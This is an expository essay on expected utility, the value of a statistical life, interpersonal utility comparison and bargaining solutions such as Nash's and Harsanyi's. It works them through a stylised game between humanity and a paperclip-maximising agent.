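The theorem assigns a utility to each whole outcome, not to a single paperclip or life. In an example from *Pinpointing Utility*, you are indifferent between a tasty sandwich and a 1 in 500 chance of spending tomorrow as a whale, and also between the sandwich and a 30% chance of sunshine in place of the usual rain. You must then be indifferent between certain sunshine and a 1 in 150 chance of being a whale. But you need not think two sandwiches are as good as a 1 in 250 chance, because you compared a day with one sandwich to a day with none, and you may be full by the second.

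Speaking of *the* utility of a sandwich, a paperclip or a life requires two assumptions. One is that the object adds the same amount of utility whatever other goods the outcome contains. (This differs from the independence axiom, although people call both "independence".) You can test it for sandwiches and sunshine by choosing between two fair coin tosses, one that gives you both or neither and one that gives you only the sandwich or only the sunshine. If the assumption holds, you will be indifferent between them. If you hate eating in the sun, you will prefer the second toss, because it never gives you both. The other assumption is that each unit adds as much utility as the one before. An agent for which this holds will be indifferent between two units for certain and a fair toss between one and three.

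The paperclip maximiser passes both tests, at least for paperclips that last equally long, so we can speak of a paperclip's utility for this agent. The cautious humanity fails the second test because the first billion lives add 0.6 to its utility and the third billion adds only 0.1, so a billion lives have no single utility for it, and neither does one life.

To save time, *Pinpointing Utility* suggests asking whether, for every number n, you are indifferent between saving n people for certain and a fair coin toss that saves either 2n people or nobody. Someone might be indifferent when n is ten but not when n is half the human race, since losing the toss would then mean extinction. The essay treats such rules as rough guides that people should revise when they find a counterexample.

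A player can save up, spend or run out of money, time or substance S, but not utility, so a game cannot require five units of utility to enter. Subtracting 1,000 from all of a player's utilities changes none of its choices, whereas losing 1,000 units of a stock could leave it deeply in debt. People also mistake utility for a stock, which is easy to do when the payoffs in a table are quantities of some resource. A man who needs five coins to pay for his dinner would much rather have five for certain than a fair toss between ten and none, so his utility is not simply the number of his coins. Similarly, when humanity cooperates, it gives up some of substance S, and with it a billion lives, but it does not transfer any utility to the agent.

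### The value of a statistical life

Governments nevertheless put a single figure on saving a life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets it at $14.2 million for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. Economists infer such figures from the way people treat small risks. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. Economists call the life saved a *statistical life*, because nobody can say whose it is, and value it at $10 million. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* applies the same method to a programme that would save ten statistical lives in a population of 100,000. The programme's benefit is the total value that those people place on cutting each person's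 risk by 1 in 10,000.

*The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces the method to a study at RAND. In 1949 the US Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike on the Soviet Union. The analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers and recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys. They gave no weight to the crews' lives because they saw no way to quantify them. Air Force leaders, many of them former pilots, were furious. RAND's economists then began to study how to value things that have no market price.

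Early cost-benefit analyses valued a life by the earnings lost at death, which left out almost everything people care about. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling introduced the term "value of statistical life" and proposed valuing reductions in risk instead. Banzhaf thinks Schelling hoped to avoid the moral difficulties of pricing lives but made them worse, because the term still suggests that economists are pricing lives.

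The calculation is an application of expected utility. For one person, let L be the utility of living with her present wealth, D the utility of dying, and m the utility that an extra dollar adds while she is alive. Reducing her risk of death by a small amount r raises her expected utility by r(L − D). Paying x dollars lowers it by about xm. She breaks even when

x / r = (L − D) / m.

Her $100 divided by 1/100,000 gives the $10 million. The right-hand side is a ratio of differences within one agent, so it stays the same however anyone rescales her utility function. (Researchers now infer comparable rates of exchange from the choices of language models.)

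Most of the evidence comes from wages, because employers have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* explains how the department chose its figure in 2013. The department found fifteen wage studies that used an improved census of deaths at work, and averaged the results of nine. Those results ranged from about $7 million to $13 million in 2012 dollars, and the average was $9.1 million. The department rejected two other studies, at about $22 million and $36 million, as implausibly high. The official figure therefore depends partly on what officials already found plausible, though rejecting those studies may have been sensible. The method also assumes that workers know how dangerous their jobs are.

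The rate also depends on income. Suppose an extra dollar is worth one two-millionth of L − D to a poor woman, so her rate is $2 million. If she becomes rich and an extra dollar is worth only one ten-millionth of L − D, her rate rises to $10 million. The rate rises because dollars have become less valuable to her, not because her life has become five times as valuable.

Economists disagree about how fast the rate rises with income. According to the department, Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy estimated in 2003 that a 1% rise in real income increases it by 0.5% to 0.6%, while Thomas Kniesner, Viscusi and James Ziliak put the increase at 1.44% in 2010. The department settled on 1%, which it uses only to update its official figure as the country's income grows. It applies the same figure to everyone, rich or poor, young or old. The department set the figure at $9.1 million for 2012 and has since adjusted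 it only for changes in prices and incomes.

This rate does not measure what a life is worth to the person living it. At $10 million, removing a 1 in 10 risk of death would be worth $1 million, which is more than most people could pay. The department accepts that its proportional rule stops holding once the payment becomes a substantial part of someone's annual income. A person can pay at most everything she has to escape certain death, and perhaps no sum would persuade her to accept it. Yet she may take a slightly more dangerous job for slightly higher pay. These choices are consistent, because she will probably live to spend the extra money.

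The rate also doesn't measure what her life is worth to others, because it is based on what people would pay for their own safety and leaves out what their families and friends would pay. Strangers' generosity is no better a measure, because it depends on whether they know who is in danger. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, Schelling (1968) observed that many people will send money for a six-year-old girl who needs an operation to live until Christmas, but few will donate if they hear that, without a sales tax, worse hospitals will cause slightly more preventable deaths.

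Attempts to vary the figure by age have provoked opposition. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency gave the elderly a lower value because they had fewer years left to live, but it backed down after a public outcry and criticism in Congress. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission valued children at twice the adult figure. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the commission withdrew that guidance in February 2026. Much of the public evidently thought these policies implied something about whose life matters more, which they would not if the figures measured only willingness to pay for small reductions in risk.

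At the department's current rate of $14.2 million per statistical life, three billion lives would come to about $43 quadrillion, far more than all the wealth in the world, because a rate for small risks is being applied to billions of people. Dividing that rate by a price of one cent per paperclip gives 1.42 billion paperclips per statistical life, but this ratio doesn't show what the paperclip agent would choose, because both prices come from human buyers.

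## What games need from the numbers, 1944 to 2022

Only some questions about the game require a rate for comparing humanity's payoffs with the agent's. An *interpersonal comparison* is a claim that one agent's utility, or gain in utility, is larger than another's. Some of game theory depends on such comparisons, but according to *On interpersonal utility theory* (1971), nobody can usefully discuss them within von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of personal preference alone, because nothing in that theory depends on them.

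There is a simple test for telling the results apart. An agent's choices fix its utility function only up to a positive affine transformation, so a theorist may multiply all the paperclip agent's payoffs by ten and still describe the same agent:

| | Paperclip agent: C | Paperclip agent: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity: C** | CC = (2, 20) | CD = (0, 30) |
| **Humanity: D** | DC = (3, 0) | DD = (1, 10) |

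If a conclusion about the game changes when the utilities are rescaled, it depends on the theorist's choice of scale. Pekeč, in *Meaningful and Meaningless Solutions for Cooperative N-person Games*, calls a statement "meaningless" when its truth depends on which acceptable measure someone uses.

### Dominance, efficiency and equilibrium

In the new table, D still dominates C for both players, and both still prefer CC to DD. Both conclusions follow from each player's ranking of the outcomes alone. Humanity compares its own 2 with its own 1, and the agent does the same, so the equilibrium can be called worse than CC without comparing one player's utilities with the other's. An early reader of Yudkowsky's post had objected that calling the equilibrium worse than another outcome required such a comparison.

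Rankings are no longer enough once the players can use lotteries. If humanity's utility is the number of lives in billions and the agent's is the number of paperclips, a fair coin toss between DC and CD is worth 1.5 to each player, and CC is worth 2. But suppose each player's utilities, from its best outcome to its worst, were 100, 12, 5 and −40. The rankings would be the same, but the toss would be worth 30 to each player and CC only 12. Both would prefer the toss, so CC would no longer be efficient. To check whether CC is efficient, a theorist needs to know how each player feels about risk, but still does not need to compare one player's utilities with the other's.

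The same is true of equilibria in which players choose their moves at random. A *mixed strategy* is a plan to play each move with some probability. Neither side has a reason to randomise in the paperclip game, because D is better whatever the other side does, so this example uses a variant. If both sides seize an extra share, they destroy all of substance S. If only one does, it gets three units and leaves the other with one.

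| | Paperclip agent: C | Paperclip agent: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity: C** | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| **Humanity: D** | (3, 1) | (0, 0) |

Each side now wants to seize S only if the other does not. The variant has two equilibria in which one side defects and the other cooperates, and a third in which both randomise. To find the third, take the cautious humanity, whose utilities for saving zero, one, two and three billion people are 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, and let q be the probability that the agent cooperates. Humanity gets 0.9q + 0.6(1 − q) on average by cooperating and q by defecting. It will randomise only if these are equal, so the agent must cooperate with probability q = 6/7. The same calculation for the agent, whose utility is linear, shows that humanity must cooperate with probability 1/2.

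If humanity's utility had been linear too, the agent would also have cooperated half the time. The ranking of outcomes is the same in both cases, so it can't determine the equilibrium. But the choice of scale makes no difference. On the scale 100u − 70, the cautious humanity's utilities are −70, −10, 20 and 30, and the equation becomes

20q − 10(1 − q) = 30q − 70(1 − q),

which again gives q = 6/7. Humanity's utilities determine the agent's probabilities, and the agent's determine humanity's, because each player must keep the other indifferent. Yet nobody has to set a number from one column against a number from the other.

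Rescaling a player's utilities doesn't change the equilibria of any game. Each move is a gamble on what the opponent will do, and rescaling doesn't change which gamble the player prefers. The player's best replies therefore stay the same, and so do the equilibria, since an equilibrium is a combination of best replies.

*Zero-sum* games, in which the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, are only an apparent exception. If a theorist multiplies one player's payoffs by ten, the sums are no longer zero, but the players still have the same best moves. The essential feature is that the two players rank all gambles in opposite orders. Whenever they do, a theorist can choose, for convenience, scales on which the payoffs add up to zero.

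### Adding the columns

Judging which outcome is best for both players together requires weighing humanity's losses against the agent's gains. Binmore (2009) begins *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* with a warning from Jeremy Bentham. Although Bentham is better known for wanting to add up people's happiness, he wrote that one might as well "pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears".

Adding lives to paperclips requires an *exchange weight*, w, which is the number of lives (in billions) that count as equal to one paperclip. The total for each outcome is then its lives in billions plus w times its paperclips.

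| Exchange weight | CC (2 + 2w) | CD (3w) | DC (3) | DD (1 + w) | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 3 | 1.25 | DC |
| w = 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | CC |
| w = 3 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 4 | CD |

Moving from DC to CC loses a billion lives and gains two paperclips, so it raises the total only if w is above 1/2. Moving from CC to CD loses two billion lives and gains one paperclip, so w must be above 2. DC is therefore best when w is below 1/2, CC when w is between 1/2 and 2, and CD when w is above 2. DD is never best, because CC has twice its total at any weight.

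At the lower threshold, one paperclip counts as much as 500 million lives, and few people would value paperclips nearly that highly. If a paperclip counted as one life, w would be a billionth, and DC would beat CC by almost a billion lives. So someone who favours mutual cooperation in this game cannot defend it as the outcome with the largest total unless they care a great deal about paperclips. They can still say that both sides prefer it to DD.

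These thresholds assume that each billion lives adds the same amount to humanity's utility. The cautious humanity loses 0.1 utility in moving from DC to CC and 0.9 in moving from CC to CD, so CC has the largest total if a paperclip counts for between 0.05 and 0.9 on humanity's scale. The upper limit is now eighteen times the lower one, up from four times. Humanity's caution makes the compromise best over a wider range of weights, but it doesn't determine which weight is right.

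Anyone who adds the payoffs as they stand is implicitly choosing w. In the original table, this sets w at 1 and makes CC best. When the agent's payoffs are multiplied by ten, the totals are 22 for CC, 30 for CD, 3 for DC and 11 for DD, so CD is best even though neither player's preferences have changed. Counting each of the agent's new units as a tenth of a billion lives would restore the original totals, so a weight is meaningful only for a specified scale.

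### Payment in a common currency

Economists often avoid choosing weights by assuming *transferable utility*, which means that players can pass utility to each other one for one, usually through money. Narens and Luce (1983) note that von Neumann and Morgenstern built this assumption into their theory of coalitions, which are groups of players who act together. The assumption greatly simplifies the theory because a theorist needs only the total that a coalition can earn, which its members can divide however they like.

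Suppose two shopkeepers can share a street so that one earns $90 a day and the other $10, or so that each earns $40. Without payments, the second shopkeeper prefers the equal arrangement. With payments, the first can offer the second $40 a day to accept the unequal one, which leaves each with $50. Payments transfer utility one for one only if both shopkeepers want dollars, have enough of them to pay, and gain the same utility from each additional dollar. Their utility scales are then tied together, so switching from dollars to cents means multiplying both shopkeepers' payoffs by a hundred.

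The dollar total does not compare the shopkeepers' welfare, because an extra dollar may matter much more to the second shopkeeper if she is poor. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* makes a similar distinction. It calls "maximize total utility" a type error, meaning that the instruction adds things of different kinds, but accepts that people can maximise an economic surplus once trade and payments give them a common currency.

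Humanity and the paperclip agent have no such currency after the game, because neither wants what the other has. If humanity preferred DC and wanted to compensate the agent for it, humanity would have nothing to offer that the agent wants.

Substance S is a better candidate, because both sides want it until it is made into cures or paperclips. In Yudkowsky's story they have no chance to hand it over, but suppose the connection stayed open long enough. If a unit of S makes either a billion cures or one paperclip, and humanity's utility is linear, a theorist can choose scales on which a unit is worth 1 to each side. Handing over a unit then lowers one side's utility by 1 and raises the other's by 1, so utility is formally transferable. The players should both cooperate, since this wastes nothing, and then divide four units of S.

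The total is 4 however they divide it. Humanity might use all four units and cure everyone, or the agent might make four paperclips and leave everyone sick. Comparing these divisions still requires w. The best division gives all four units to humanity if w is below 1 and to the agent if w is above 1. If w is exactly 1, every division is equally good.

The rate at which S converts lives into paperclips does not determine w. If the agent learned to make ten paperclips from a unit, a billion lives would correspond to ten paperclips instead of one, but a paperclip would be no less important to the agent. For the cautious humanity, S does not even work as a currency. A unit is worth 0.6 to it when it has none and 0.1 when it already has two, so no choice of scale makes every transfer one for one.

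### Nash's bargaining rule

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) found a way to predict a settlement without a currency or an exchange weight. He considered two people who can both gain from an agreement and will keep it once made. He assumed they are rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. They may agree on a lottery. The *disagreement point* is what they get if they reach no agreement, which in the paperclip game would naturally be DD.

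Nash asked what a reasonable rule for choosing the settlement would have to satisfy. In modern terms, he imposed four conditions:

- *Efficiency*: the players do not settle on one outcome when another is better for both.
- *Scale invariance*: replacing either player's utility function with a positive affine transformation of it does not change the settlement.
- *Symmetry*: if the players' positions are interchangeable on some choice of scales, they get equal utilities on those scales.
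- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if the players would settle on some outcome, they still settle on it after losing other options that they would not have chosen.

Only one rule satisfies all four. If x and y are the players' utilities from an agreement, and d and e are their utilities at the disagreement point, they choose the agreement for which

(x − d)(y − e)

is largest, among those that leave neither player worse off than disagreement would. The choice of scale makes no difference to the settlement. Multiplying y and e by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the largest stays the largest, and adding a constant to both leaves the difference between them alone.

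In the paperclip game, CC gives each side a gain of 1 over DD, so the product of their gains is 1. A lottery with a 90% chance of CC and a 10% chance of DC averages 2.1 billion lives and 1.8 paperclips, so its product is 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. Replacing DC with CD gives the same product. No other lottery has a higher product than CC, so the players settle on (2, 2). Multiplying the agent's payoffs by ten raises the product for CC to 10 and the products for the two lotteries to 8.8.

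To apply Nash's proof to this game, we measure each player's gain from DD, so that CC becomes (1, 1). No available lottery gives the players gains that add up to more than 2. We can then imagine a larger, symmetrical game that includes every available option and in which the gains still never add up to more than 2. By symmetry and efficiency, the players of that game would settle on (1, 1). Removing the options that humanity and the agent do not have leaves (1, 1) available, so by independence they settle on it too. In other games, the gains with the largest product may not be (1, 1), but scale invariance lets us rescale each player's gains until they are. Nash showed that no available gains then add up to more than 2, because otherwise some lottery would give gains with a product above 1.

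His own example has Bill and Jack bartering without money. Each of them values a collection of goods at the sum of its parts.

| | Book | Whip | Ball | Bat | Box | Pen | Toy | Knife | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | Bill | Bill | Bill | Bill | Bill | Jack | Jack | Jack | Jack |
| **Utility to Bill** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| **Utility to Jack** | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

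Under Nash's rule, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat in exchange for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. Nash remarked that the two utility functions were arbitrary. Multiplying Jack's numbers by ten would not change this trade, but it would change the division with the largest sum. With Nash's original numbers, that division leaves the ball with Bill, who values it at 2, while Jack values it at 1. After the multiplication, it gives Jack everything except the pen, which could go to either because both value it at 10.

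Nash showed that if Bill and Jack could also use money, and each one's utility were roughly linear in money, his rule would give both the same money profit. The shopkeepers would also make equal profits if they got nothing without an agreement.

### More options and equal gains

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed of Nash's conditions. A bargainer can use options that favour him as bargaining chips, so it seems odd that losing them should not weaken his position. Under Nash's rule, adding options can also leave a bargainer worse off, even when the new options improve what she could get. Suppose two people get nothing without an agreement and can choose between utilities of (100, 0), (75, 75) and (0, 100), or any lottery over these. They settle on (75, 75). If (100, 70) becomes available, they move to it, because the product of its utilities is 7,000, compared with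 5,625 for (75, 75). The second person loses 5, although the most she could get has risen for almost every level of utility the first person might receive.

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a different set of conditions that also leads to a single rule. They replaced independence with *monotonicity* (Rachmilevitch, *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*). Under this condition, if one player's possibilities improve while the other's best possible result stays the same, the first player must not end up with less. Their rule gives each player the same fraction of the largest gain it could have without leaving the other worse off than disagreement would. In the example, both people would get 75 before the new option appears and about 77 afterwards.

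The most humanity can hope for in the paperclip game is an even lottery between CC and DC, which saves 2.5 billion people on average and leaves the agent with an average of one paperclip, the same as in DD. The most the agent can hope for is an average of 2.5 paperclips. Compared with DD, each side can gain at most 1.5, and CC gives each of them two thirds of that. Multiplying the agent's payoffs by ten raises its gain at CC to 10 and its largest possible gain to 15, so CC still gives it two thirds.

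Another rule, which Kalai published in 1977, gives both players the same gain in utility and makes that gain as large as possible. It also selects CC in the original game. But when the agent's payoffs are ten times as large, CC gives the agent a gain of 10 and humanity a gain of 1. To equalise the gains, the players would need a lottery with a 4/7 chance of CC and a 3/7 chance of DC. On average, this lottery saves about 2.43 billion people and makes about 1.14 paperclips, so each side gains about 1.43 on its own scale.

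| Rule | Original payoffs | Agent's payoffs multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | CC | CD |
| Nash | CC | CC |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | CC | CC |
| Equal gains | CC | Lottery between CC and DC |

The same change of scale shifts the outcome under the largest-sum rule in the agent's favour and the outcome under the equal-gains rule in humanity's favour. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, suggests calling rules like Kalai's "comparable utilities" solutions, because they suit cases where someone already knows the ratio between the players' scales.

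Such a ratio would also resolve a conflict among the conditions. Rachmilevitch points out that no efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rule satisfies both independence and monotonicity. Nash's is the only such rule that satisfies independence, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only one that satisfies monotonicity. The equal-gains rule satisfies all of these conditions except scale invariance. A theorist who considers both independence and monotonicity essential therefore has a reason to want interpersonal comparisons.

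### What the bargaining rules leave out

The rules of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky don't depend on the size of the units, so they don't depend on how much is at stake. Suppose that S cured mild headaches and humanity's payoffs were one headache for every billion lives. If humanity felt the same way about risking headaches as about risking lives, both rules would still select CC. The agent would get its two paperclips whether that meant a billion fewer lives saved or one fewer headache cured.

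They also leave out need, except through its effect on people's attitudes to risk, where it can count against the needy person. Suppose a rich man and a poor woman must agree on how to divide $90, or get nothing. His utility is the number of dollars he receives. Hers is the square root of the number she receives, so she would be equally happy with $22.50 for certain or a fair coin toss between $90 and nothing. Nash's rule maximises x√(90 − x), where x is the man's share, so he gets $60 and she gets $30. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would give her about $34. If she is cautious because she cannot afford to go home with nothing, her poverty reduces her share under both rules.

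The paperclip game has a similar result. If humanity is cautious and the agent's utility is linear, Nash's rule still selects CC, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule selects a lottery with a 1 in 31 chance of CD, which would give the agent a third paperclip. The agent gets this chance because humanity fears losing everyone.

The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* questions whether this is fair and objects that the rules take the disagreement point for granted. In an example from Amartya Sen, unemployed workers may accept terrible wages because the alternative is starvation. Nash's rule counts only what each side gains over disagreement, so it takes the threat of starvation as given. In another example, two friends on a Greek island find a $100 note. One of them spotted it, but only the other has the passport they need to change it into euros. If their preferences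 are the same, the rule divides the money equally, although both might think the finder deserves more.

The institute goes further and argues that Nash's rule involves an interpersonal comparison after all. When a man and a woman divide a sum of money, the rule picks the split at which the ratio of marginal utility to total utility gain is the same for both. If a bolder person took the woman's place, the man's share would shrink, so the rule must involve comparing something about her with something about him.

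That is correct, but the ratios concern risk. If a person's gain so far is U and another dollar would add U′, she would accept a risk of up to about U′/U of losing the whole agreement to get that dollar. The ratio is 1/60 for the man with $60 and 1/(2 × 30), also 1/60, for the woman with $30. They settle where both would take about the same risk of a breakdown for one more dollar. Anyone can find these probabilities from each person's own choices, without knowing whether the woman needs the dollar more.

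### Weights drawn from the game

Some theorists have gone back to adding utilities, but they derive the weights from the game. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, published in 1969, held that people who bargain have to decide how badly they want things, as well as what they want. He accepted an outcome as the value of a game only if some pair of weights makes it both efficient (it has the largest weighted total) and equitable (each player gets a fair share of the gain). In the paper's opening, which Cambridge University Press put online (2009), he calls comparability a "nonbasic, derivative concept", meaning that the theorist gets the comparisons by solving the game instead of assuming them at the start.

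For two players with a disagreement point, the method works by trial and error. The analyst chooses weights for the players' utilities and pretends that the players can transfer weighted utility. The analyst then finds the largest possible total and splits its gain over the disagreement total equally between the players. If the players cannot reach that division without transfers, the analyst tries other weights.

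If a paperclip counts as 0.8 billion lives, the largest total, in billions of lives, is 3.6 at CC, compared with 1.8 at DD. An equal split of the difference would give each side a gain of 0.9. But at CC humanity gains 1 and the agent's weighted gain is 0.8, so humanity would have to transfer 0.1 to the agent, and it has no way to do so. If a paperclip counts as one billion lives, the totals are 4 at CC and 2 at DD, so each side should gain 1, and at CC each does. The game's payoffs therefore determine an exchange weight of one billion lives per paperclip.

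This is absurd as a comparison of welfare. The weight also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with welfare. Suppose another medicine would save 1.5 billion people if the talks failed. Humanity would then gain only 0.5 from CC over disagreement, while the agent would still gain 1. The players would still settle on CC, but the weight that equalises their gains would be 1/2. A paperclip would count for half as much as before because humanity had a better alternative, even though neither player's values had changed.

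Hart notes that for two players, Shapley's value and John Harsanyi's earlier one, from 1963, both coincide with Nash's solution. Both give the same outcome when each player's utility scale is changed separately. With more players, the two values can differ, because Harsanyi's depends more on what smaller coalitions would do. In 1980 Alvin Roth and Wayne Shafer published examples in which such values gave counterintuitive results, and a long debate followed. Hart thought the truth lay somewhere between the two sides.

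Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, reaches Nash's rule from moral philosophy. He imagines someone choosing for a group without knowing which member she is. As a utilitarian, she would maximise the average of the members' expected utilities, and as an egalitarian, she would maximise the lowest. Both procedures need a unit for each person's utility, and a bad choice of units distorts them in opposite ways. Garrabrant's Cookie Monster gets so much utility from each cookie that the utilitarian gives him nearly everything. His Oscar the Grouch gets so little from anything that the egalitarian devotes nearly everything to cheering him up. Multiplying the agent's payoffs by ten has both effects on a small scale, shifting the outcome towards the agent if we maximise the sum and towards humanity if we equalise gains.

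Garrabrant assumes that the chooser knows her probability of being each person and has a zero point for each person's utility. The chooser can then find units for which the utilitarian and the egalitarian recommend the same action. She first chooses the action that maximises the average logarithm of expected utility. Rescaling a person's utility only adds a constant to its logarithm, so her initial units do not affect this choice. She then sets everyone's unit so that each person gets 1. With two equally likely people, maximising the average logarithm is the same as maximising the product, so this is Nash's rule. With three or more people, other units can also make the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree, as Garrabrant acknowledged after a reader asked, unless everyone must end up with the same utility. If DD is the zero in the paperclip game, humanity and the agent each gain 1 at CC, and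 a paperclip again counts as a billion lives.

In *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, also from 2022, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer Diffractor finds the weights by introducing an imaginary currency. Near any efficient outcome, the players can trade a little of one player's utility for a little of the other's at some rate, which the currency can use. A paperclip trades for half a billion lives between DC and CC, and for two billion between CC and CD. At CC, any rate from 1/2 to 2 (in billions of lives per paperclip) works, and 1/2 and 2 are also the thresholds for w.

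Diffractor then asks what the players would owe each other in this currency. The calculation splits the game into two parts. In one, the players act as a team and share the total equally. In the other, each tries to get as far ahead of the other as it can and receives half the difference. If w is 1, the team does best at CC, where each side's half is 2. In the contest, both sides defect and the difference is 0. Each side is therefore due 2 + 0, which CC already gives it, so neither owes anything. At any other rate between 1/2 and 2, one of them would owe something. The contest leads to DD as the disagreement point, so it doesn't have to be assumed. Diffractor found that Harsanyi had reached the same solution in 1963.

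Diffractor is uneasy about the solution because it rewards threats, especially those that would harm the opponent more than the player who makes them. Suppose the agent could respond to failed talks by destroying humanity's share of S and killing a billion healthy people, while keeping one paperclip for itself. The disagreement point would become (−1, 1). If humanity could make no threat in return, Nash's rule would then select a lottery with a 3/4 chance of CC and a 1/4 chance of CD, which saves 1.5 billion people on average. The weight of a paperclip would rise from one billion lives to two billion. Diffractor declines to call such settlements fair and uses a nonsense word, "chaa", for what a neutral alien might arrive at. One reader replied that ugly results were no objection, since any concern the players have for each other is already included in their utility functions.

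The weights that Shapley, Garrabrant and Diffractor derive describe each player's bargaining position and don't compare the players' welfare. Anthony DiGiovanni, commenting on Garrabrant's essay, gave the example of a world where 99.99% of agents are paperclip maximisers without feelings. If they have as much bargaining power as everyone else, there may be a reason to make more paperclips. If they are all shut in a box, DiGiovanni sees no reason to, but if they felt really sad about the lack of paperclips, he would care about making more even with the box shut. A weight derived from the game would depend on whether the maximisers could get out of the box, but not on whether they felt sad, as long as they made the same choices.

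## Comparing utility between people, 1932 to 2025

Weights drawn from bargaining depend on what each side could do if the talks failed. To say that a cure does more for a patient than a paperclip does for the agent, someone has to compare the two benefits directly, and in 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no science could do this. He was answering a popular argument for redistribution, which held that an extra pound means less to a man the more he has, so moving a pound from a rich man to a poor one should increase total satisfaction. Robbins replied that the premise is about each man separately, while the conclusion compares the rich man's loss with the poor man's gain. Each man's choices show how he ranks his own options. But if the rich man insists that he feels the loss more than the poor man would enjoy the gain, no observation of either man can refute him, and neither man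 can look into the other's mind to check.

Robbins accepted that other people have satisfactions and that everyone compares them in daily life, but he denied that evidence supports those comparisons. He thought they rested on conventions, such as the assumption that people in similar circumstances are equally capable of satisfaction. In his view, these conventions might be good for politics, but they were not findings of economics.

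Many economists then looked for ways to judge policies without comparing anyone's utility. One test approves a policy if the winners gain enough money to compensate the losers, even if they never do. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, object that this test brings the comparison back in a worse form, because it treats an extra dollar as equally good for everyone, however rich. Binmore shares the view that if nobody could compare utilities, rational ethics would have little or no content.

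### Levels and gains

People can compare either *gains* or *levels* of utility. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) imagines having a ticket to a Mozart concert that he can't use and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. He is comparing their gains, as people usually do in everyday life. Someone who says she is better off than the average slave in ancient Rome is comparing levels. Amartya Sen pointed out in 1970 that it might be possible to make either comparison without being able to make the other.

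Suppose one dose of medicine would raise either Ann's utility from 1 to 4 or Ben's from 6 to 8. An observer who can compare only their gains may add 10 to all of Ann's numbers and still describe the same facts, while one who can compare only their levels may square everyone's numbers.

| Numbers | Ann, without and with the dose | Ben, without and with the dose | Who gains more | Who starts worse off |
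|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and 4 | 6 and 8 | Ann | Ann |
| 10 added to Ann's | 11 and 14 | 6 and 8 | Ann | Ben |
| All squared | 1 and 16 | 36 and 64 | Ben | Ann |

A utilitarian wants the largest sum, so he gives the dose to whoever gains more. Adding 10 to Ann's numbers makes no difference to him, but squaring everyone's numbers makes him switch from Ann to Ben. The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging a society by how its worst-off members fare, a principle called *maximin*. If "worst-off" means having the lowest utility, a follower of maximin gives the dose to Ann even after the squaring, but switches to Ben if Ann's numbers go up by 10. Utilitarianism therefore needs comparable gains, and maximin needs comparable levels. (Rawls later defined the worst-off as those with the fewest "primary goods", which spares his followers from comparing utilities.)

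Squaring is not allowed if the numbers come from gambles, because it changes how large one of Ann's gains is compared with another. Harsanyi shows that anyone who accepts such numbers and can compare levels must be able to compare gains too. Suppose someone established that humanity is exactly as badly off with nobody saved as the agent is with no paperclips, and exactly as well off with three billion saved as the agent is with three paperclips. The two gains would then be equal. Each player's gambles already fix the size of its other gains relative to that one, so every gain on one side would be comparable with every gain on the other. If both utilities were linear, the exchange weight w would be 1. Two matching levels are enough, but it is hard to see what would establish even one. (The zero-to-one rule, which gives everyone's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, simply stipulates two.)

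### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi gave two separate arguments for adding utilities, and only one of them compares people. The other is a theorem that he published in 1955. It has three conditions:

- Each person's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- Society's preferences, or those of whoever judges on its behalf, satisfy them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is also indifferent between them.

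The theorem is that society must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the individual utilities. If society also prefers any outcome that at least one person prefers and nobody opposes, all the weights are positive.

The paperclip game shows how this works. Assume that humanity's utility is linear in lives, and add an outcome in which all of substance S is lost, so that both players get 0. Let W be society's utility, with W = 0 for that outcome. A fair coin toss between CC and losing everything gives the players averages of 1 and 1, which is what they get from DD. Both are indifferent, so society must be too, and

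W(DD) = ½W(CC).

A fair toss between DC and CD gives them averages of 1.5 and 1.5. So does a 75% chance of CC with a 25% chance of losing everything. Therefore

½W(DC) + ½W(CD) = ¾W(CC).

If we choose society's unit so that W(DC) = 3, and write 3w for W(CD), then W(CC) = 2 + 2w and W(DD) = 1 + w. These are the totals we got by adding lives to w times the number of paperclips. An arbiter who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must rank the outcomes by these totals for some w, even if she has never thought of adding lives and paperclips. But the conditions allow any positive w, so she may still rank DC, CC or CD first.

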